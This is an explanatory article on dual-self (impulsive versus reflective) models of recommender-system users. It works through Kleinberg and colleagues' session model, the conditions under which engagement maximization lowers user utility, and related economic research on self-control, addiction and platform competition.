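# Dual-self models of recommender users, and when maximizing engagement lowers user welfare

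## What is a dual-self user, and why does a recommender need to know?

A dual-self model describes one person as two decision-makers who disagree. One reacts impulsively to whatever is in front of it, while the other looks ahead and cares how the evening or the year turns out. Economists have used such models since the early 1980s to explain why people save less than they mean to. More recently, computer scientists have applied them to recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, posts or films a person sees next on services such as YouTube, TikTok and Netflix. These systems learn mainly from what users do. If the impulsive side produces much of that behaviour, the system may serve that side instead of the one that looks ahead.

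In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the problem. A party guest eats nearly all the chips in a bowl within reach, almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The host may be right. But the guest may also be hoping someone will move the bowl, even while reaching for more, and in that case refilling it makes the evening worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine. Banning chips from parties would be an overreaction, since most guests enjoy some. People also differ in how well they resist the same food, and some cannot leave a bowl of nuts alone while others have no trouble with it.

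### What a recommender learns from behaviour

A platform that recommends content is in the host's position. It records features of each item, predicts how a given user will respond to it, and ranks the items accordingly. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) traces the current approach to matrix factorization, which a Netflix competition made popular in 2006. This technique takes a mostly empty table of users and films and estimates the missing entries from patterns in the existing ones. Newer systems use neural networks for much the same job. US adults spend an average of 46 minutes a day on YouTube, 48 on TikTok and 61 on Netflix, according to figures cited in the paper.

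These systems predict engagement, meaning user behaviour that the platform can observe, mostly clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. In the simplest dual-self model, engagement is the number of items in a session. Platforms also use engagement to judge changes to the service through A/B tests, in which the company shows two groups of users different versions and compares how they behave.

A platform that treats engagement as a guide to what users want relies on an assumption economists call revealed preference, which is that people's choices show their preferences. Anwar and colleagues break this assumption into two premises. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which scores how much each option benefits them. The second is that users always pick the highest-scoring option available. If both hold, the chosen item is the best one on offer, so a platform that learns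 to predict choices has learned what is good for its users.

The assumption is convenient because behavioural data arrive in enormous quantities at no extra cost, while satisfaction surveys yield a tiny fraction as much. It is also often right. In a conference poster on their model, Kleinberg and colleagues note that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. But clickbait also gets many views, and few people are glad to have read it.

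Film rentals show more clearly how a person's choices can contradict each other. Anwar and colleagues describe research by Katherine Milkman and co-workers on Quickflix, a service that posted DVDs to its customers, which found that the order in which people rented films differed from the order in which they returned them. People queue a film intending to watch it some later evening, but they decide what to watch on the night itself. Kleinberg and colleagues give documentaries as the typical film that people feel they should watch, and action movies as the typical film that they want to watch. Both queueing and watching are behaviour, so a company that relied on revealed preference would still have to decide which one to treat as the user's preference.

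### The two selves and their labels

Dual-self models describe the user as two selves rather than a single utility function. The impulsive self responds to the appeal of the item at hand and ignores later consequences. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own in these models, though whether it deserves that standing is contested. At the party, the reflective self has a target number of chips in mind, perhaps zero, while the impulsive self reaches for the next chip no matter how many came before it.

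In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, the impulsive self acts first. If an item appeals to it, the user continues to the next item before the reflective self can consider leaving. If the item doesn't appeal, the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account the later items it will sit through only because the impulsive self keeps going. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. The model can therefore describe a familiar kind of user who mostly avoids a platform but stays for a long time after opening it.

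Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self "system 1" and the reflective self "system 2". The names come from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic, intuitive processes from slow, deliberate, effortful ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose the terms for their evocativeness and do not rely on the psychological meaning. Their model requires only two sets of preferences that can conflict and a rule for which of them governs a given decision. The mathematics does not depend on which part of the brain an impulse comes from, or on there being two separate mechanisms. Anwar and colleagues assume even less about psychology. They give each item an enrichment, which is its worth to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull, but take no position on what in the user's mind produces either.

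### Where the idea comes from

In 1759, Adam Smith described self-control as a struggle between the passions and an impartial spectator. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin introduced the first formal dual-self model of self-control in 1981, according to *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Thaler's Nobel prize. They divided a person into a planner, who cares about lifetime utility, and a doer, who cares only about the present. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is mentally taxing, or through rules that limit the doer's choices.

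Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, replaced the single doer with a succession of short-run selves, each acting in one period. They have the same preferences about the present as the patient long-run self, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Before a short-run self acts, the long-run self can change its preferences by giving up some utility. Because the short-run self then just acts on those preferences, the conflict between the selves reduces to an optimization problem with one decision-maker, which makes the model more tractable than its predecessor. In support of the model, Fudenberg and Levine cited imaging studies that associate impulsive and planned behaviour with different brain areas, but they allowed that it could also be read as describing a single self with two interacting subsystems.

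Another line of work describes a conflict between a person's selves at different times. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this present bias. In the standard model, a person's total utility is present utility plus β times the discounted sum of all later utilities, where β is below 1.

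Suppose that β is one half, that there is no other discounting, and that a workout takes 6 units of effort now and brings 8 units of health later. Working out today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so the person skips it. Working out tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1, so the person plans to go. When tomorrow comes, the workout is again worth −2, and the person skips it again. Laibson (1997) pointed out in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that such people have a motive to constrain their own future choices.

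*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models temptation as a property of the available options, without multiple selves. Its diner prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger if there is one on the menu. Even if she resists and orders the vegetarian dish, having the hamburger on the menu makes her worse off, because resisting takes effort. She would therefore prefer a menu without it, even though her preferences do not change between morning and noon.

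Despite these differences, the models predict much the same pattern of choice. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, group them in a broad class in which people choose more impatiently for the present than for the future, for example by choosing ice cream for today and kale for tomorrow. They named the class "present-focused preferences" and avoided the word "bias" because using it would prejudge the behaviour as a mistake.

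The recommender models borrow selectively from these earlier models. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is closest to Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer, with two selves present at once. But Thaler and Shefrin's planner can restrain the doer with effort, whereas the reflective self can do nothing while an item on the feed holds the impulsive self's attention. Its surest defence is to stay off the feed. Anwar and colleagues' model is closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's because it attaches temptation to items.

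### What users foresee and what platforms cannot see

Users can protect themselves by staying away only if they foresee that they will stay too long. Economists call people sophisticated if they correctly anticipate their own future impulses, and naive if they do not. In Ericson and Laibson's terms, a fully naive person expects to have no such impulses in future, and a partly naive one expects them but underestimates their strength. A sophisticated user with ten minutes to spare knows that they will spend an hour on the feed and considers this when deciding whether to open the app, while a naive user expects to spend only ten minutes.

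People seem to be partly sophisticated and partly naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence of sophistication, because only someone who expects to give in would pay to have fewer options. They also observe that people repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. They show that when the reward is immediate, sophisticated people can do worse than naive ones, because they expect to give in later anyway and so see less point in holding out now.

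Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is sophisticated, meaning that the user can accurately estimate a visit's overall value, even without knowing every detail of how the content affects them. This assumption is favourable because a sophisticated user will abandon a platform that makes them worse off, while a naive user may keep coming back.

In these models, a user is worse off when time on the platform is worth less than the outside option, which is whatever the user would gain by spending that time elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues contrast someone who would otherwise be scrolling aimlessly through another app with a student who ought to be preparing for an important exam. The same decent film could be a gain for the first and a loss for the second. One of the three authors once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned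 it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where the alternatives were much worse.

The platform observes behaviour, but not the outside option or the conflict between the selves, and different users can behave identically. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no two different values of it would produce the same distribution of observed data. A guest who loves chips and a guest who regrets them may empty the bowl at the same rate. If so, the host could measure that rate precisely over a thousand parties and still not know which guest is which. More data of the same kind do not help when a quantity is not identifiable. The host needs either a different kind of data, such as an answer to a question, or an assumption about guests that rules out one of the two explanations.

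### A platform that means well

A platform can leave its users dissatisfied even if its only goal is to make them happy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume such a platform, which sets aside the common explanation that companies hold on to users' attention because they earn money from it. The platform cannot observe happiness, so it infers what users want from what they choose (revealed preference) and maximizes engagement. Some changes raise engagement because the content is better, and others because the content is harder to stop consuming. Both lead to longer sessions, which the platform treats as a sign that it is doing well.

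They extend the point to outsiders with no commercial stake, such as the maker of a browser plugin that re-ranks users' feeds on their behalf, based on what they have clicked and watched. Without further information, the plugin too can only push engaging content to the top. Changing who controls the ranking, or how they make money, would not by itself remove the error.

Profit may still be harmful, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny it. They argue that even someone who blames profit needs an accurate model of users, if only to work out which practices a regulator should restrict. They also give two reasons to expect more trouble from platforms than from ordinary hosts and restaurants. First, a restaurant knows the nutritional content of what it serves, whereas a platform typically has no direct measure of what its content does for people. Second, a platform can select very precisely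 from a huge and constantly growing supply of content, like a host who could engineer each chip to maximize how many the guest eats.

Some experiments support the complaint that users regret their time online. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that long sessions always reflect high value. They do not show that engagement is always a bad guide, and in the salad bowl example it is not. The open questions are when the content that holds people longest is also the content they value, and what a platform could measure or assume, beyond engagement, to correct its recommendations when it is not.

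## How does the session model connect time spent with utility?

The session model describes one visit to a feed. A user consumes items, such as posts or videos, one at a time, and after each item either moves on to the next or leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues use four numbers, three for how the user responds to the content and one for what the user could gain elsewhere. These numbers determine how long an average visit lasts and how much the reflective self gets out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues presented a preliminary version at a conference in 2022 and published the full paper in *Management Science* in 2023.

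### Who decides whether the visit continues

While the reflective self is interested, an item is worth v to it on average. Items vary in value, but the user knows the average. W is the value of spending the same time on the outside option, so the net gain from an average item is v − W. Only the ratio of v to W matters for behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues usually set W to 1. If v is then 3, an average item is worth three times as much as the alternative.

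After each item, the reflective self has a probability q, called the span of the content, of still getting value from continuing. Otherwise, it has had enough and gets no value from any later item in the visit. A tutorial that answers the user's question straight away has a low span but may be exactly what the user wanted.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the same behaviour follows if the user has an appetite of unknown size. Each item fills some of it, and users realise they are full only afterwards. In this version, high-span content fills the user up slowly.

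After each item, the impulsive self makes the user continue to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the word for food that makes people want another bite.

While the reflective self is still interested, its prospects are the same as when it opened the app, because v, q, p and W have not changed. It therefore continues if the visit was worth starting. Once it has had enough, each further item only lowers its utility by W, so it leaves at the first opportunity.

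The impulsive self therefore affects the visit only once the reflective self wants to stop, when it can keep the user on the feed. Until then, the user would go on to the next item anyway. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) later uses a similar division, in which the reflective self decides whether to engage and the impulsive self determines for how long.

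### Deriving utility and session length

A visit has up to two parts: time spent on items that the reflective self wants, and an overrun in which only the impulsive self keeps the user there.

The user always consumes a first item. The reflective self wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). Each has an average net value of v − W, so together they contribute (v − W)/(1 − q).

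The overrun starts only if the last wanted item also appeals to the impulsive self. The overrun includes at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, so its expected length is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). The reflective self gets no value from these items and loses W on each, so its expected loss from the overrun is pW/(1 − p).

Adding the two parts gives the expected utility of a visit, S, and its expected length, T:

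S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the formula for S gives a negative number, the reflective self does not open the app, and both S and T are zero. The equations hold even if the items that appeal to the impulsive self tend to be the ones the reflective self values. The user consumes every item in the wanted part of the visit, moreish or not, so the average value of those items stays at v.

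Both equations contain the same two lengths, 1/(1 − q) and p/(1 − p), which means that they can be combined:

S = v/(1 − q) − W × T

The first term is the total value the user gets from the visit. The second is what the same time would have been worth elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version of this identity for sessions of a given length to work out what satisfaction surveys could reveal.

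The identity shows why a longer visit can be good or bad for the user. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. If q = 0.75 and p = 0, the average visit lasts four items and is worth 8 to the reflective self, because the user wants all four. If q = 0.5 and p = 2/3, the average visit also lasts four items but is worth only 2, because the user wants only two of them.

Value, by contrast, affects whether a visit happens but not how long it lasts. With q = 0.5, raising v from 3 to 4 makes each visit worth 2 more to the reflective self but leaves the average session length unchanged.

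Without moreish content, the equations support the usual case for maximizing engagement. When p = 0, S is (v − W) × T, so if v and W stay fixed and v exceeds W, a platform that lengthens sessions raises its users' utility. The case is weaker when v can also change, because a platform might lengthen sessions by showing content of lower value.

### Why engagement climbs and then collapses

Suppose that a platform can make its content more moreish without changing its value or span. Let q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1. On average, the reflective self wants two items per visit, which are worth 6 in total. Since W is 1, its utility is 6 minus the length of the session.

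| Moreishness (p) | Average overrun if the user visits | Session length (T) | Reflective utility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

In a typical visit at p = 0.8, the user might watch two videos worth 3 units each and then have seen enough. But the second video and the next three are hard to turn away from, so the user watches four more before stopping. They have received 6 units of value and spent time worth 6 units elsewhere.

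At any higher p, the visit would be worth less than the alternative, so the user stops coming. If a platform gradually raised p, sessions would grow from two items to six and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". The platform would see no warning in its session data, and its results would look best just before the user leaves, because each increase in p lengthens sessions by more than the last. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds one item, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three.

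Their Proposition 3.1 shows that whenever only p can vary, the value of p that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as S is positive, a small increase in p lengthens the session without driving the user away, so engagement can still rise. The maximum therefore comes where S reaches zero and the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that an indifferent user visits.

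By the combined identity, S reaches zero, and the user quits, when T = v/((1 − q)W). This is the total value of a visit divided by the value of spending one item's worth of time elsewhere. In the example, it is six items. A user with better things to do, for whom W is 1.5, would quit once sessions reached four items. A platform whose users have different outside options would lose them at different session lengths, so its total engagement need not collapse all at once.

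One person's outside option can also vary from day to day. Suppose p = 0.9, with q = 0.5 and v = 3 as before. On an ordinary evening, with W = 1, a visit would be worth −5, so the user stays away. On a long train journey with little else to do, W might be 0.5. A visit is then worth +0.5, so the user opens the app and consumes 11 items on average, of which the reflective self wanted two. Someone who mostly avoids an app but stays for a long time after opening it may therefore like the content. Even on the evenings when they stay away, each wanted item is worth far more to them than the alternative.

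Kleinberg and colleagues connect the cold-turkey result to people who publicly announce that they are deleting an account, and remark that these are often the heaviest users. They offer no data for this. People also leave platforms for reasons unrelated to moreishness, such as a change of ownership or because their friends have moved elsewhere, so sudden departures alone would not confirm the model.

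### When interest fades gradually

In the basic model, the reflective self's interest ends abruptly. One item is worth v on average, and the next may be worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades at a steady rate, so the first item is worth v on average, the second γv, the third γ²v, and so on, where γ is below 1.

The reflective self must now consider how far into the session it is. Whenever it has control, it compares leaving with staying until it next gets control. Because the impulsive self may take over in between, that stretch lasts 1/(1 − p) items on average and costs W/(1 − p). If the user has already consumed t items, the expected value of the stretch is γᵗv/(1 − pγ). The reflective self stays if the value is at least as large as the cost, or equivalently if

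γᵗv/W ≥ (1 − pγ)/(1 − p).

The left-hand side shrinks as the session goes on, so there is a last position, t*, at which the reflective self is willing to continue. After t*, it leaves as soon as it can. If the first item is at position zero, the expected session length for a user who visits is t* + 1/(1 − p).

The right-hand side grows with p, so when content is more moreish, the reflective self chooses to leave earlier because it expects to have trouble leaving later. In the basic model, by contrast, p affects the decision to visit but not when the reflective self wants to stop.

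As a result, engagement no longer rises smoothly with p. Take γ = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, so that successive items are worth 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on:

- At p = 0, the user consumes two items and gains 2.5.
- As p rises to 0.5, the average session grows to three items and utility falls to 2. The reflective self is now indifferent about choosing a second item.
- Just above p = 0.5, it stops choosing the second item, and the average session drops back to two items.
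- As p rises further to 0.8, the session grows to five items and utility falls to zero. Beyond that, the user quits.

Utility does not jump when the session shortens at p = 0.5. The reflective self gives up an item at the point where continuing and leaving are equally good, so the change does not affect its utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, utility changes continuously even where session length jumps.

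The cold-turkey pattern also appears in this version. The longest sessions in the example still come just before the user quits, and they leave the user with no net utility. The quitting point is also the same as in the basic model. Setting t to zero in the condition above and rearranging gives (v − W)/(1 − γ) = pW/(1 − p), which is the basic model's break-even condition with γ in place of q. However, fading interest makes session length harder for a platform to interpret. A small drop may mean only that users have become warier, while their utility has been falling all along.

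### Assumptions about the feed

For simplicity, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent draws from the same distribution and that the feed does not adapt during a session. They acknowledge that items at the top of a ranking may differ from those further down, but argue that a session uses up only a small part of the available content, so the quality of what remains should not change much.

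This assumption implies that, with fixed values of p and q, a session never becomes less likely to end as it gets longer, which can be tested against session data. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the chance that the user leaves after the first item is 10%, because the user leaves only if the reflective self has had enough and the impulsive self doesn't keep them there. Later in the session, the reflective self has almost certainly had enough, so the chance of leaving after each item approaches 20%.

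In *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming*, Vasiloudis, Vahabi and colleagues (2017) analysed about four million listening sessions from a major music service and estimated how each listener's chance of stopping changed during a session. For 44% of listeners, that chance fell as the session went on.

One explanation is that p and q vary between occasions. A person may play a couple of songs on a short walk and leave music on all day at work, so the sessions that have already lasted an hour are mostly the workday ones. Each kind of session could still fit the model, even though the mixture does not. Vasiloudis and colleagues also caution that some of the variation between listeners may be sampling noise, and their result may not carry over to video feeds because music often plays in the background. Their result is still a reason not to estimate a single p and q for a user from sessions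 of different kinds.

### Assumptions about the user

In the model, past visits don't affect later ones. A user who spent three hours on a feed yesterday starts today with the same p, q and v as one who stayed away. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person wants or enjoys later consumption. They suggest adding habit formation in future work.

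There is experimental evidence that habits affect social media use, and that using less for a while makes it easier to use less later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report on a 2020 field experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used social media 8% less than the control group.

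Allcott and colleagues note that habits alone need not make people worse off, because people can also form habits that benefit them. Habit becomes a concern when combined with weak self-control, because giving in today makes giving in tomorrow more likely. Using an economic model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use. Their volunteers were not representative of US adults, and short-form video has grown a lot since 2020. If the result holds more widely, the session model understates the harm from moreish content, because it includes the time lost when today's session runs too long but not the effect on later visits.

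The model also assumes the user is sophisticated. Someone who has used an app for months might well have a fair idea of whether their visits are worthwhile, although that estimate could lag if the platform keeps changing its content.

Utility can fall below zero if users misjudge what a visit is worth. Suppose p is 0.9 in the running example, but a naive user believes it is 0.5. They expect to gain 3 from each visit but lose 5. They keep coming back as long as the mistake persists, so engagement keeps rising with p past the point where a sophisticated user would quit. The cold-turkey result therefore depends on users noticing that they are worse off.

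It also depends on the reflective self deciding whether to open the app. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. They obtained viewing histories from 107 TikTok users and used a questionnaire to group them by how likely they were to be addicted. The group most likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for the least likely group. Their sessions were not significantly longer, lasting between eight and nine minutes in both groups, but they came back every four to five hours on average, compared with every nine hours for the least likely group.

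In the session model, impulse lengthens visits but never starts them, so we would expect compulsive users to have unusually long sessions. Yang and colleagues' sample is small, and they had to infer when sessions ended, counting any gap of more than about three minutes as a break. A user who kept putting the phone down and picking it up again would therefore appear to have many short sessions instead of one long one. Frequent visits could also reflect a worse outside option or greater enjoyment. But if users do open the app on impulse, even someone who knows exactly how each visit will affect them can keep making visits that leave them worse off.

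## When does maximizing engagement pick the content users value least?

A platform that maximizes engagement picks whichever content produces the longest sessions. This can have three outcomes for the user. Under alignment, that content also has the highest reflective utility. Under divergence, some other content would have been worth more to the user. Inversion is the extreme form of divergence, where longer sessions always mean lower utility among the content the user would still accept, so the platform picks the content in that group that the user values least.

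### Comparing two kinds of content

The identity from the session model, S = v/(1 − q) − W × T, separates the total value of a visit from the cost of the time it takes. It therefore provides a test for any two kinds of content, A and B, that the user would accept. If A has the longer sessions, it is worse for the user when

(total value of A) − (total value of B) < W × (T for A − T for B).

The left-hand side is the extra value that A provides, and the right-hand side is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the extra time. If A adds three items to the average session and W is 1, A must provide at least 3 more units of value to leave the user no worse off. For someone with little else to do, whose W is 0.5, 1.5 more units are enough. The same change can therefore help one user and hurt another. An A/B test would measure the difference in T, but not the difference in value or W.

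If all the available content has the same total value, the left-hand side is zero, and each item added to the average session lowers utility by exactly W. Ranking content by engagement then exactly reverses its ranking by utility, as in the earlier example where only moreishness varied.

Inversion can also occur when longer sessions bring more value, as long as the increase is always less than W per additional item. If the increase is always more than W, engagement and utility are aligned. Divergence without inversion can occur when total value grows quickly at first and more slowly later.

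### Content manifolds

A platform selects content by features it can observe, such as topic or format. It cannot directly choose or observe the moreishness (p), span (q) and value (v) of that content. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content can produce the content manifold. With p, q and v as the axes of a three-dimensional space, the manifold is a curve, surface or region. A platform that changes its recommendations moves to another point on the manifold, but sees only whether sessions get longer or shorter.

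Kleinberg and colleagues give three examples of simple manifolds. Each is a curve along which the platform can increase a single quantity, z. Suppose that W is 1 and all three curves start from content with p = 0, q = 0.5 and v = 3. The average session with this content lasts two items and is worth 4.

On the first curve, increasing z improves quality. Span and value rise together, while moreishness stays at zero. At z = 0.25, q is 0.75 and v is 3.25, so the average session lasts four items and is worth 9. Engagement and utility are aligned all along this curve, so maximizing one also maximizes the other.

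On the second curve, increasing z raises only moreishness, which produces inversion. When p reaches 2/3, the average session again lasts four items but is worth only 2. If a platform saw its average session double from two items to four, it could not tell from session length alone whether it had halved its users' utility or more than doubled it.

On the third curve, more moreish content is also more enjoyable. Let p = z and v = 3 + 2z, with q still at 0.5. The utility of a visit is then

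S = (2 + 2z)/0.5 − z/(1 − z) = 4 + 4z − z/(1 − z).

| z | Session length (T) | Total value | Reflective utility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.88 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

As z increases, total value grows at a constant rate of 4, while the overrun grows at a rate of 1/(1 − z)², slowly at first and then very fast. The two rates are equal at z = 0.5, where utility peaks. At z = 0.75, sessions are two and a half times as long as at z = 0, but the user is no better off. Engagement keeps rising until z is about 0.88, where the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away, so a platform that maximizes engagement chooses the lowest utility the user will accept.

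Kleinberg and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that, for this third kind of curve in general, utility peaks strictly between z = 0 and z = 1, and maximizing engagement leaves the user with zero utility. The claim about the peak requires value per item to rise with z at a rate above W(1 − q), a condition that appears only in the proof. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 and the rate is 2. Below the threshold, the time lost to even a little moreishness outweighs the benefit of better content, so utility peaks at z = 0 and the curve is inverted from the start.

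The result also depends on the range of z the platform can reach. If no content with z above 0.5 existed, the platform would maximize engagement at z = 0.5, which is best for the user. A platform could therefore maximize engagement for years with good results, and start to harm its users only when its supply of content grew or its ranking became more precise.

### Two causes of divergence, and a guarantee

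Kleinberg and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 applies to any content manifold with at least one option that the user strictly prefers to staying away. It compares the content that maximizes utility with the content that maximizes engagement. If the second has strictly longer sessions and strictly lower utility, at least one of the following must hold:

- The engagement-maximizing content is more moreish.
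- The engagement-maximizing content has a longer span but a lower value per item.

To see why, suppose the engagement-maximizing content is not more moreish. Then its overruns are not longer and do not harm the user more. Its sessions can therefore be longer only because users want more items, which means its span is longer. Since the visit is still worth less, the wanted part must be worth less even though it contains more items, so the value of each item must be lower.

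The theorem narrows down the causes of divergence, but a platform cannot use it as a list of content to avoid. On the third curve, for example, the content at z = 0.5 is more moreish than the content at z = 0 but also better for the user.

Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above some cap c, and that the value of all content is within d of a typical value v₀. Compared with the best available content, engagement-maximizing content then costs the user at most

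2d × T + c(v₀ + d)/(1 − c),

where T is the average session length for the best content.

The first term covers differences in value. The platform may choose content worth up to 2d less per item, and this loss adds up over the session. The second term covers moreishness. If all items have the same value, a longer session can contain fewer wanted items only if its overrun is longer. An overrun lasts at most c/(1 − c) items on average, and at worst each of these items replaces one the user would have valued.

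If c is 0.1, v₀ is 3, d is 0.1, and sessions with the best content last four items, the user loses at most 1.1 from a visit worth about 8. If c is 0.8 instead, the bound exceeds the whole value of the visit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The first term of the bound also grows with session length, so small differences in value matter more on a service that people use for hours.

Kleinberg and colleagues call a manifold that meets both conditions "salad"-like. Neither condition is enough alone. Content of equal value can still differ greatly in moreishness, and content with no moreishness can still differ in value. A platform that relies on engagement in effect assumes that both conditions hold for its content.

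### Mixing content from several sources

Most feeds combine several sources of content, such as sports highlights and science videos. Kleinberg and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that if the platform fills each position in the feed at random, with a fixed probability for each source, the feed behaves like a single source whose p, q and v are weighted averages. Users decide whether to continue before they see the next item, so their decision depends only on the average properties of what might come next. The platform can therefore reach every point on the straight line between two sources, or every point in the triangle formed by three.

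The third curve above could come from such a mixture. Suppose one source offers tutorials, with p = 0 and v = 3, and another offers comedy clips, with p = 0.9 and v = 4.8. Both have a span of 0.5. A visit is worth 4 to the user if the feed is all tutorials and −1.4 if it is all comedy, so the user would stay away from an all-comedy feed. But the best feed for the user is about 56% comedy, and a visit to it is worth 5. The feed that maximizes engagement is about 98% comedy, with just enough tutorials to keep the user coming.

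Banning the comedy clips would therefore raise the utility of users of the engagement-maximizing feed from 0 to 4, but the best mixture would give them 5. The mixture does so well because the average overrun, p/(1 − p), grows faster and faster as p rises. The overrun averages nine items in a feed of comedy alone but only one in the best mixture.

Break reminders work similarly. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with low moreishness and low value but a high span, since it does little to satisfy the user's appetite for content. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no moreishness or value, has a span close to 1, and takes as long as any other item. In a feed with p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and v = 3, where the user is about to quit, the reminders raise utility from 0 to 1.2 and shorten the average session from 6 items to 4.8. If p is 0.1, they lower utility from 3.9 to 3.7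 because the user rarely needs the interruption.

These calculations hold the supply of content fixed, but creators may change what they make in response to the platform's ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models this response. In its model, if all users are alike and their baseline utility is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending content at random. With two types of user, either policy can be better. The platform's own choices may therefore make the content manifold worse, and a test that holds supply fixed would miss this.

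### How far can utility fall?

In the examples so far, the average utility of a visit never falls below zero, because sophisticated users stay away from a platform that would make them worse off. With this participation floor, the most users can lose from maximizing engagement is the utility the best available content would have given them, which is 5 on the third curve. An individual visit can still leave a user worse off.

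Naive users do not have this protection. As in the earlier example, someone who underestimates p can lose on every visit and keep coming back. If they never learn, engagement has no maximum. With q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 lengthens their average session from 11 items to 21 and triples their loss per visit, from 5 to 15.

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, consider a platform with both kinds of users. In their model, harmful content increases the time people spend on the platform but lowers their utility. Rational users take the harm into account when deciding whether to join, while naive users ignore it. A monopoly platform can either show as much harmful content as rational users will tolerate, which keeps everyone on the platform with zero utility, or show only harmful content, which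 drives rational users away and leaves naive users with negative utility.

Suppose revenue is proportional to time spent, and people spend 40 minutes a day under the first strategy and 60 under the second. The second strategy then earns more if more than two-thirds of users are naive. Below that share, the rational users protect the naive ones, because the platform has to keep its content tolerable for everyone. But Banchio and colleagues note that a platform that personalizes its content would make this choice separately for each group of users it can distinguish. People in a mostly naive group would then lose that protection.

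They cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems. People can have weak self-control and know it, so these users are not necessarily all naive in the usual sense. But Banchio and colleagues also count users as naive if they are aware of the harm but unable to act on that awareness, and the floor fails for these users as well. It can also fail for users with good self-control if they come across a platform's content elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of media embedded in other platforms, where the reflective self has no chance to refuse the visit.

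Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find that whether competition between platforms helps users depends on how much time users have to spare. In their model, a more addictive service gives users less value from joining but makes each further minute more attractive. If users have plenty of time, a monopolist raises addictiveness until they are indifferent about joining. With two platforms, these users can refuse one and still use the other, so competition leaves them at least as well off as under a monopoly.

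If users have little time, the result reverses. A monopolist already gets all the time they can give, so it gains nothing by making its service more addictive. Two competing platforms each make their service more addictive to take time from the other, and users end up worse off than under the monopoly. Competition may also fail to help if most users are naive. Banchio and colleagues find that the dominant platform then shows naive users as much harmful content as it can, while its rival attracts the rational users and leaves them with zero utility.

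### Divergence without an impulsive self

The second cause of divergence in Theorem 4.1, longer span with lower value, does not involve moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues' example is a long series of instructional videos where a short, simple one would have been enough. If a tutorial provides 6 units of value in total, with W = 1 and p = 0, a concise version that takes two videos on average, each worth 3, gives the user a net gain of 4. A padded version that takes five videos, each worth 1.2, gives a net gain of 1. The user has good reason to watch every video in the padded version, because each is worth more than the alternative. The platform promotes the padded version because people watch it for longer. Since both versions have the same total value, ranking them by engagement exactly reverses their ranking by net gain.

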